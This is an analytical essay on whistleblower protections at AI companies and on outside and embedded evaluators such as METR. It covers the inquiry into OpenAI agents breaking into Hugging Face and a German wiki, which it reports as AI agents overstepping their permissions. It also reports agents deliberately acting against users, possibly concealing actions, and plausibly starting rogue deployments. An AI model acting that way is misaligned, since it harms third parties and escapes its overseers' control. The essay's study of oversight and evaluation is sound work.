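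Clear written rules would help, whichever account is correct. An employee who sees colleagues lose their jobs without explanation has to guess what is forbidden, and the safest choice is to stop talking to outsiders entirely. Clear rules would also make it easier for OpenAI to justify punishing a real leak.

In their 29 October letter, led by Representative Greg Casar of Texas, the House Democrats asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and called on Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They requested answers by 13 November. Unlike a subpoena, a letter from members of Congress does not compel a reply.

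### What the law protects

Three existing laws and one federal bill are the most relevant to staff at AI companies. The Defend Trade Secrets Act includes an immunity for whistleblowers, at 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b). California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, since 2 August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties.

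| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. § 1833(b) | Any individual, including contractors and consultants | A trade secret, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Immunity from trade secret claims; nothing for dismissal |
| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk; a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role with power to investigate | A lawsuit for a court order against the retaliation, with legal fees |
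| EU directive and AI Act | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | The company or the authorities; the public under certain conditions | Compensation and interim relief; protection from liability for necessary disclosures |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security gaps that expose advanced AI to theft | Federal regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or a superior | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a federal lawsuit; reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

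The federal immunity covers more people in the United States than the other protections do, but it protects them the least. It stops a company from winning a trade secret case against an employee who sends a confidential document to a prosecutor, but it does not stop the company from dismissing that employee. Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts. The penalty for leaving it out is fairly mild, since the employer only loses the ability to recover extra damages and legal fees in a trade secret case against an employee whose contract omits it.

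SB 53 is stronger for those it covers. A developer may not make or enforce a contract or policy that prevents a protected report, so an NDA cannot block one. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting process and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law protects only staff whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers a serious danger by chance may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality and unsafe working conditions.

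The EU directive lets workers report to the widest range of recipients. A worker may go to the authorities without telling the company first, and the European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. The worker may go public if the authorities fail to act, generally within three months, or if there is good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public interest. Once the worker shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to justify its treatment of them. No contract can waive these rights. The protection depends on the laws of EU member states, however, so an employee in San Francisco could probably report to the AI Office but not use the directive to contest a dismissal.

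The federal bill would extend much of this protection across the United States. It went to a Senate committee when it was introduced. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current two-year term ends, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Fraud law also protects some whistleblowers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, even if they only tell a superior. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when the company listed in November 2026. If Anthropic misled investors about its safety testing, an employee could report it as fraud. OpenAI's staff mostly lack this protection while the company stays private, although another federal law protects people at private companies who report violations directly to the SEC. Neither law is much use to an employee whose company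 has described a serious risk honestly.

### Legal but dangerous conduct

The "Right to Warn" letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks it raised were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 has since closed part of that gap.

Suppose a developer cuts its safety testing of a new model from six weeks to one, and a member of its safety team thinks this is reckless. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so if the company's framework promises six weeks, the cut probably violates the law and the employee can report it. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, there may be no violation, in which case the employee must rely on the law's provision about catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than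 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The employee might reasonably worry about a hurried test without being able to say that it posed a specific danger on that scale.

Developers therefore influence how much their own staff may report. The vaguer a company's framework is, the fewer violations there are for staff to report, and several companies have weakened their promises in the past two years.

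Under the federal immunity, the same employee would have to suspect a violation of law before giving a trade secret to an official. The EU directive goes a little further and covers acts that are lawful but defeat the purpose of the rules. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if no one had broken the law and the harm would not be catastrophic.

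### Contractors and outside evaluators

SB 53 does not protect contractors. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm.

Outside evaluators have even less protection. An evaluator's employee might sign a developer's NDA and then find that the developer has concealed a dangerous test result. The federal immunity would let that person disclose trade secrets to a government official if they suspected a violation of law. SB 53 would not protect them from retaliation, because they do not work for the developer. The proposed federal act would cover independent contractors, but it is unclear whether that includes the staff of a separate non-profit. The EU directive comes closest to covering this case, since it protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers.

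Although a developer cannot dismiss an evaluator's employee, it can refuse to let the evaluator test its next model. Laws against workplace retaliation are poorly suited to that kind of punishment, and a small non-profit may fear losing access more than a lawsuit.

The October dismissals, by contrast, involved employees who spoke to evaluators. None of the four measures lists private organisations such as METR or Redwood as recipients of confidential reports from employees. If Korbak told METR more than OpenAI had authorised, these laws would probably not protect him for doing so, even if everything he said was true and important. He would have a better claim if he could show that OpenAI had really dismissed him for raising concerns with his managers. The second principle of the "Right to Warn" letter is that companies should provide a confidential channel to independent experts. A law requiring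 such a channel would have to specify which organisations qualify and how they must protect what they learn.

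## Two outside investigations and the terms companies set

An evaluator invited by a company can see confidential material without breaking any rule, but its contract sets how much it sees and how much of that it may publish. METR completed two such investigations in 2026 and was unusually open about the terms of both. Its Frontier Risk Report assessed the internal models of four companies. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

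### From invitation to publication

An engagement of this kind goes through roughly eight steps, though some of them may overlap or repeat:

1. The company invites the evaluator or accepts its proposal.
2. They sign a contract, which normally includes an NDA and settles whether the company must approve what the evaluator publishes.
3. They agree on the scope, meaning the questions, the dates and the models.
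4. The company provides access to models, records and staff, sometimes only at its own offices.
5. The evaluator writes a private report, which can draw on everything it saw.
6. The company reviews the report, points out mistakes and comments on the wording.
7. The company redacts what it wants to keep private.
8. The evaluator publishes the rest.

The company has more bargaining power than the evaluator at almost every step. It can decline to invite anyone, and an evaluator that rejects its terms usually gets no access. The evaluator's bargaining power comes mainly from its reputation, because a company that wants to cite an outside review needs one that people will believe.

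A review from October 2025 shows how much control a company could keep. OpenAI had fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to find out whether a malicious user could push it past the company's danger thresholds, and METR (2025) examined the method. OpenAI supplied guidelines on which recommendations were in scope, and an NDA required METR to submit its public post for "review and approval". METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. A review like this can improve a company's tests, but the public sees only a text that the company has approved.

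### How METR keeps companies' secrets

Companies would share very little with an evaluator that leaked. In February 2026, METR described how it sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", which only people on a particular project may see. The levels cover information about METR's funding and relationships with companies as well as its access to models. METR marks documents and chat channels with a prefix that shows their level.

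When a company shares an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even with people who know which model it is, and call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on that evaluation can run the model or read its output, and they work in a secret copy of METR's software. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

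Some of the slips METR warns about are easy to make. An employee might name a project in a calendar entry that shows on the display outside a meeting room, or bet in a public prediction market on something they have inside knowledge of. METR also warns employees against confirming that it lacks access to something, because a listener could work out by elimination what it does have.

METR's staff may comment on AI companies, but they must use only public information and make clear that they are doing so. For example, they may say that a particular company's safety framework lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should not say that no company has a model that comes close to doing a certain task, presumably because listeners would treat the remark as inside knowledge.

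These rules are sensible for an organisation that works with several competing companies, but they remove some informal checks. If an executive described an unreleased model misleadingly, a METR researcher who had tested it normally could not dispute the statement unless public evidence contradicted it. Outsiders also cannot infer anything from METR's silence about a company, because METR keeps confidential whether it has access.

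### The Frontier Risk Report

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models, raw chains of thought, and non-public information about the models' abilities and the pace of the companies' progress. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

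METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote one public report on all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments. No company could veto the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts.

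Each company could still redact or anonymise its own non-public information. It could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it approved some of that information for publication.

If five companies had joined and one had left after reading a worrying private report, the public report would have named only the other four, and readers would not have known about the fifth. Companies with bad results have the most reason to leave, so silent exits can make the industry look safer than it is. The list of participants does not show whether a missing developer, such as xAI, declined, withdrew or was never invited.

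METR offered the silent exit partly to protect its working relationships with the companies, and some companies might well have refused to join without it. Announcing the participants at the start instead would let outsiders notice a withdrawal, even if they never learned the reason. That would put off some companies, but those that joined would find it harder to leave over a bad result.

METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected the work in other ways. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its conclusions.

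Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, but METR had a reason to be stricter with unflattering claims than with flattering ones, and readers cannot see which claims it dropped. The lack of comparisons is probably a bigger problem for outsiders. A customer or a regulator would want to know which of the four companies monitored its agents worst, and few outsiders were better placed than METR to tell them.

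A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This is probably true of METR and any single company. METR's position should improve as more companies take part, because a refusal then stands out, but only if outsiders can see who has refused.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR describes the Frontier Risk Report as more rigorous than any earlier outside study of catastrophic AI risk, but acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Earlier evaluators had so little access that a study could be more rigorous than theirs and still not provide that accountability.

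### The scope of the Hugging Face inquiry

OpenAI had no legal duty to let anyone investigate the July incident. On 29 July it agreed to an inquiry by three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked as a contractor for METR. Following its usual policy, METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the researchers used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

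OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the researchers reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They had seven questions to answer. The first six were which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. METR had proposed similar questions in an earlier post. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the nature of the test had contributed to the models' behaviour.

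The agreement left out several other subjects:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- whether the models would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how OpenAI could correct it
- how effective OpenAI's safeguards were and how far the security breach went
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its planned remedies would work

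The researchers could therefore describe the models' actions but not judge OpenAI's. OpenAI told METR that it chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was that day, and Hugging Face's account supports this. But the models continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date, so the cut-off excluded events that bear directly on the company's security.

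The scope also did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report, which came out the same day. The researchers did not see that report before publication, but OpenAI had read and commented on several drafts of theirs.

### Three visits

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI later added about 200 more, along with the full record of messages on the agents' main channel, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the researchers warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the material was.

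On 3 August the researchers sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data, but said they were happy to continue with what they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything. It invited the researchers back on 5 and 6 August to answer their questions. Afterwards, METR reported that the transcripts seemed to contain only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis, put the share at roughly 30%, and invited the researchers back again.

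On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers had already seen. This brought the total to about 1,300. METR estimated that the final set captured a little over 90% of the relevant activity from 7 to 13 July.

This is the best evidence that OpenAI wanted the inquiry to succeed. It also shows how an evaluator can get more access without any power to demand it. METR measured what was missing and intended to publish the result. If OpenAI had refused the third visit, METR's report would have warned readers that most of the evidence was absent.

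The researchers still had much less than METR thinks a full investigation needs. The table compares what they had with the needs METR set out in the earlier post, which The Decoder summarised.

| Needed for a full investigation | Available to the three researchers |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
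| Complete transcripts, or the environments in which the agents worked | About 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | None |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site, and four weeks from agreement to publication |

The model that the investigators could not query is the one OpenAI calls the "highly persistent internal model". OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, since OpenAI's isolation had just failed and running the model again would have carried some risk. But without access to the model, the investigators could not change the instructions or the task to see whether it behaved differently, so they had to infer causes from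 records of a single episode.

Time was the other main constraint. The researchers had on-site access to the larger set of transcripts for only two days, or about 200 transcripts per person per day. Many transcripts were several million tokens (words or parts of words) long, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that model.

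METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reviewing. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but was not confident it would have noticed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the AI analysis was often wrong or missed key details.

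METR points out that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help. That is a good defence of the researchers' method, but a weaker one of the time limit. A model from another developer might have been less likely to be biased in favour of OpenAI's agents, though OpenAI might not have wanted to give its raw transcripts to a competitor's model.

### What OpenAI removed

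In their private report, the researchers quoted more than 100 passages from the models' raw chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased other passages in curly brackets, with angle brackets around any part whose meaning it was unsure of. It left out at least one passage because it could not quote it and did not understand it well enough to paraphrase.

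Thirty short quotations can illustrate how the models reasoned, but they are too few for a reader to check METR's interpretation. This matters because a judgement about whether a model meant to deceive someone can depend on its exact words.

OpenAI could redact any other non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms, which it had agreed at the outset to let METR publish. Its redactions included some context about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR also changed the drafts' "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments. METR acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

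Both of METR's reports open with a redaction summary statement. In the August version, METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. The statement is useful because METR had seen the material that OpenAI removed. The two tried to agree on wording that would tell readers about each redaction, and METR would have qualified the statement if they had failed to agree over something important. A company can therefore delete a finding, but it risks a public warning that something important is missing.

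The statement does not mean that OpenAI removed little, because METR alone judges what is important. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR did not qualify the statement even though the companies had removed a number of interesting supporting details. The statement also does not cover redactions that the text mentions, such as the one about the internal model's training, or evidence that METR never received.

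The narrow scope further weakens the assurance. The researchers drew no conclusions about why the behaviour arose in training or how well OpenAI responded to it. Information relevant only to those subjects could not have been important to their conclusions, so OpenAI could have removed it without affecting the statement.

### Critics and METR's reply

Several critics thought these limits undermined the whole inquiry. Kahn lists their questions, including why OpenAI allowed only six days on site, restricted the scope and had not preserved about 10% of the logs. METR gives a more innocent explanation for the gap in its records: some of the agents' activity disappeared when their computing environments reset, and some transcripts appear to end early.

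Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the inquiry to a plane crash investigation, arguing that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope in this way. Kahn wants a regulator that can investigate such incidents and compel companies to hand over evidence. Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, rejects intellectual property as an excuse. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about protecting their intellectual property.

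The National Transportation Safety Board asks manufacturers to help investigate American plane crashes because their engineers know the aircraft best. But the board chooses the questions, can subpoena evidence and writes the conclusions itself. The Hugging Face inquiry would have needed OpenAI's help under any system, but unlike a manufacturer in a crash investigation, OpenAI also controlled the scope and the redactions.

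METR replies that OpenAI widened access twice, answered questions openly and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during an unusually busy period. Forlini quotes a statement in which METR called the arrangement "an excellent precedent for independent investigation of misalignment incidents". METR also worries that companies will stop inviting investigators if the first ones make them regret it. At least one other company has continued to work with METR, since it has published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026.

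Despite the limits, the researchers reconstructed most of what happened on the questions the inquiry covered, and they corrected a common account of why the models had attacked Hugging Face. Without their work, the public would have had only OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts. But calling the inquiry a precedent is risky, because another company could copy the restrictions and describe them as normal practice. Staff may also be less forthcoming next time, now that OpenAI has dismissed the employee who was METR's technical contact.

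Excluding any wider pattern from the investigation soon looked like a serious omission. On 7 September, twelve days after the report came out, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) described an earlier incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. The incident closely resembled the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it. OpenAI's researchers had told METR that the models had shown related behaviour since at least May, but METR had agreed not to assess whether there was a broader pattern. If that question had been in scope, OpenAI would have had to tell the investigators about the wiki or knowingly keep it from them.

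## Evaluators who work inside companies: publication rights and pay

In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR depended on OpenAI to assemble the records. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Embedded evaluators can look for records themselves instead of waiting for someone to choose them. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. The companies then had to settle what the evaluators could publish and who would pay them.

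### What embedded evaluators can see

Until recently, many outside testers saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A misaligned model could start a rogue deployment during internal use, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before any customer sees it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere staff use it. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

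Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the incident supports it, because most of the agents ran on an internal model.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow the company's decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to staff directly. In cases described earlier, such evaluators could have used their view of training to check OpenAI's assurance to METR that it had not pressed a model to hide misaligned reasoning. They could also have followed the decision to let a test continue after the alarm of 27 June and asked staff why they made it. They might have heard from staff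 in May that models were reaching the internet without permission.

An embedded evaluator might still miss a problem. OpenAI's own employees had the same access and did not connect the warnings. An outsider has less to lose by raising an alarm, but also knows less about which oddities are normal.

### The September promises

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), made the first commitment to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He said Anthropic would do so whatever its competitors did, and asked every frontier developer to do the same. The evaluators would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes and finished models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, describes the access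 as permanent.

Anthropic's risk reports and model documentation already ran to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei therefore promised that evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Altman also said he would welcome evaluators with employee-like access.

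Amodei compares the plan to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. The comparison makes the plan sound stronger than it is, because bank supervisors work for the government, can demand records by law, and can't be made to leave by the bank. Even so, they can become too close to the people they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to review its supervision, and he found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks.

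SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

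The critic's point about authority is hard to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. But the critic also praises METR's candour, and an evaluator may still publish something useful even if Anthropic could dismiss it at any time.

Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October by giving six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that it is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has had early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, cautioned that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

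### The dispute over publication

Two days before that announcement, Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that evaluators' findings would reveal trade secrets and that their staff could take proprietary information to rivals.

The fear is reasonable, because someone who spends months inside Anthropic will learn which research directions failed and would still know them when starting work at OpenAI. Outsiders also target the evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models from it in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

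One of the two precautions the negotiators discussed was to have company employees observe the evaluators as they worked. An observer might stop an evaluator from copying a file, but would also learn what the evaluators suspected before they had finished investigating. Staff might be less frank with an evaluator if a colleague were listening, particularly at OpenAI after the October dismissals.

The other precaution would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make secrets less likely to pass between companies, but it would also make the companies harder to compare. A large evaluation firm could keep separate teams for separate clients, but a small non-profit might not have enough experts to do that. If the ban covered whole organisations, each organisation would depend on one company for all its embedded work.

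*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's essay. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past this demand, according to one of the two sources. The article mentions no similar shift at OpenAI.

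Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods, draw their own conclusions and decide what to publish. But it reserves the right to review and approve what a new firm publishes until the firm is familiar with its models. OpenAI denied wanting a veto over entire reports. It said that it normally cuts confidential details and that evaluators may tell readers if the cuts were large.

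Both replies leave the companies some control. A right to approve a report lets a company block a conclusion it dislikes. Anthropic wants this right because a new firm might misunderstand its models, but that concern would equally justify a right to comment. A right to redact leaves the conclusion in place but lets a company remove the evidence for it. Stan also mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that the developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Those terms would go well beyond what either company described.

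### METR's November reports on Anthropic

The best evidence of the terms in force comes from two reports that METR published on 5 November. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from both, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

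A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Research acceleration is an extreme case, because the records that show how far AI has sped up a company's work may also show a competitor how to do the same.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows that an evaluator can still publish a disagreement under these terms. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

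*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

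The public statement was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. Nobody outside the company could have corrected that impression without the private figures. Readers still have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face inquiry, wrote this in a personal capacity six weeks before the November reports. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, which currently lack the detail needed to copy a method that works. Publishing more would also let scientists with no stake in a company's speed join the discussion. If evaluators have to show their evidence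 and methods, a company gains less by choosing a friendly evaluator.

Cotra also doubts that "verifying" companies' safety claims is the right first task, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. On this view, embedded evaluators should work more like scientists and investigate open questions about risk. Redaction is more damaging to that kind of work, because an auditor checking a precise claim can report a pass or a fail without revealing the data, but a scientific finding without its data persuades only people who already trust the scientist.

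### Conditions from researchers and critics

Within a week of Amodei's and Altman's offers, a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton set out detailed conditions for embedding evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access*, 2026). The table compares the main conditions that evaluators and critics proposed that autumn with what each company has accepted.

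| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Employee-like access during development (Apollo Research) | Six METR staff have had it since October | Promised; it plans to let outside groups test models during training |
| Evaluators control their own conclusions (both companies' September promises) | Accepted for established evaluators; new firms need approval | Accepted in principle; it says it does not want to approve whole reports |
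| Evaluators publish the evidence behind their conclusions (Cotra) | Limited; it redacted most of the key evidence in November | Limited; it usually removes secret details |
| Readers learn about important redactions (METR) | Accepted | Accepted for large cuts |
| Evaluators do not depend on the company for money (Anthropic's own criteria) | Accepted in principle, but it pays Accenture | METR took no payment for the Hugging Face inquiry |
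| The company cannot revoke the evaluator's authority (SE Gyges) | Not accepted, though Amodei wants a law on embedded evaluators | Not accepted |

The companies have conceded most on access and least on the evidence that evaluators may publish. Access is easier for them to concede because information shared with six people under contract can still be kept secret. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation. Until a legislature passes such a law, either company can withdraw what it has granted.

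### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

On 18 September, Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company with annual revenue of about $70 billion, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work and will evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

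Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic acknowledges in its announcement that independent evaluation has no settled funding system and that better arrangements than direct payment exist. It also admits that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic and Accenture have other business together. In December 2025 they announced a joint group to sell services built on Anthropic's Claude models, and Accenture planned to train about 30,000 of its employees to use the models. Accenture therefore earns money when large companies trust Claude, and it could lose customers after a damaging report on Claude's safety. Anthropic presents Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI as an advantage, and it may well be one for testing everyday safeguards.

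In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole could easily survive without Anthropic's money. Even if Anthropic spent its entire $1 billion on fees to Accenture, which it has not said it will do, the payments would average $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue. But the people who write the reports work for Faculty, which is much smaller and might depend heavily on the contract.

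Anthropic's publication rules could make the conflict worse. Anthropic keeps a right to approve reports from new firms. If Accenture counts as one, Anthropic can block reports from the evaluator it pays but not from METR, which it does not pay. In that case, readers should give a favourable report from Accenture less weight than the same report from METR, even if Faculty's testers were as skilled as METR's.

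### How payment biases auditors

Most audits involve judgement calls, such as whether a weakness is serious enough to report. An auditor who wants to keep the contract may decide many of these in the client's favour without lying.

Suppose an evaluator earns $20 million a year from a developer and expects the work to last four more years, for a total of $80 million. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the contract by 25 percentage points, it would cost the evaluator an expected $20 million. Leniency would also cost the evaluator money by hurting its reputation, but only if outsiders found out about it.

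Bond ratings offer a fairly clean test of whether it matters who pays an evaluator, because one rating agency changed who paid it. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors for its ratings of corporate bonds, while its rival Moody's already charged the companies that issued the bonds. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in a 2012 paper. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it. After it began charging issuers, the difference disappeared, and its ratings rose mainly for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, such as those likely to bring in higher fees. The study shows that who paid affected the ratings, but not which agency's ratings were more accurate before the change.

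Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy by changing the rules for a random group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes at once, so payment alone may not explain the whole effect.

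The evidence from financial auditing is more mixed. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other services, and approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to companies they audit. But a study published that year by Mark DeFond and colleagues found no sign that auditors with larger consulting fees were less willing to warn that a client might fail.

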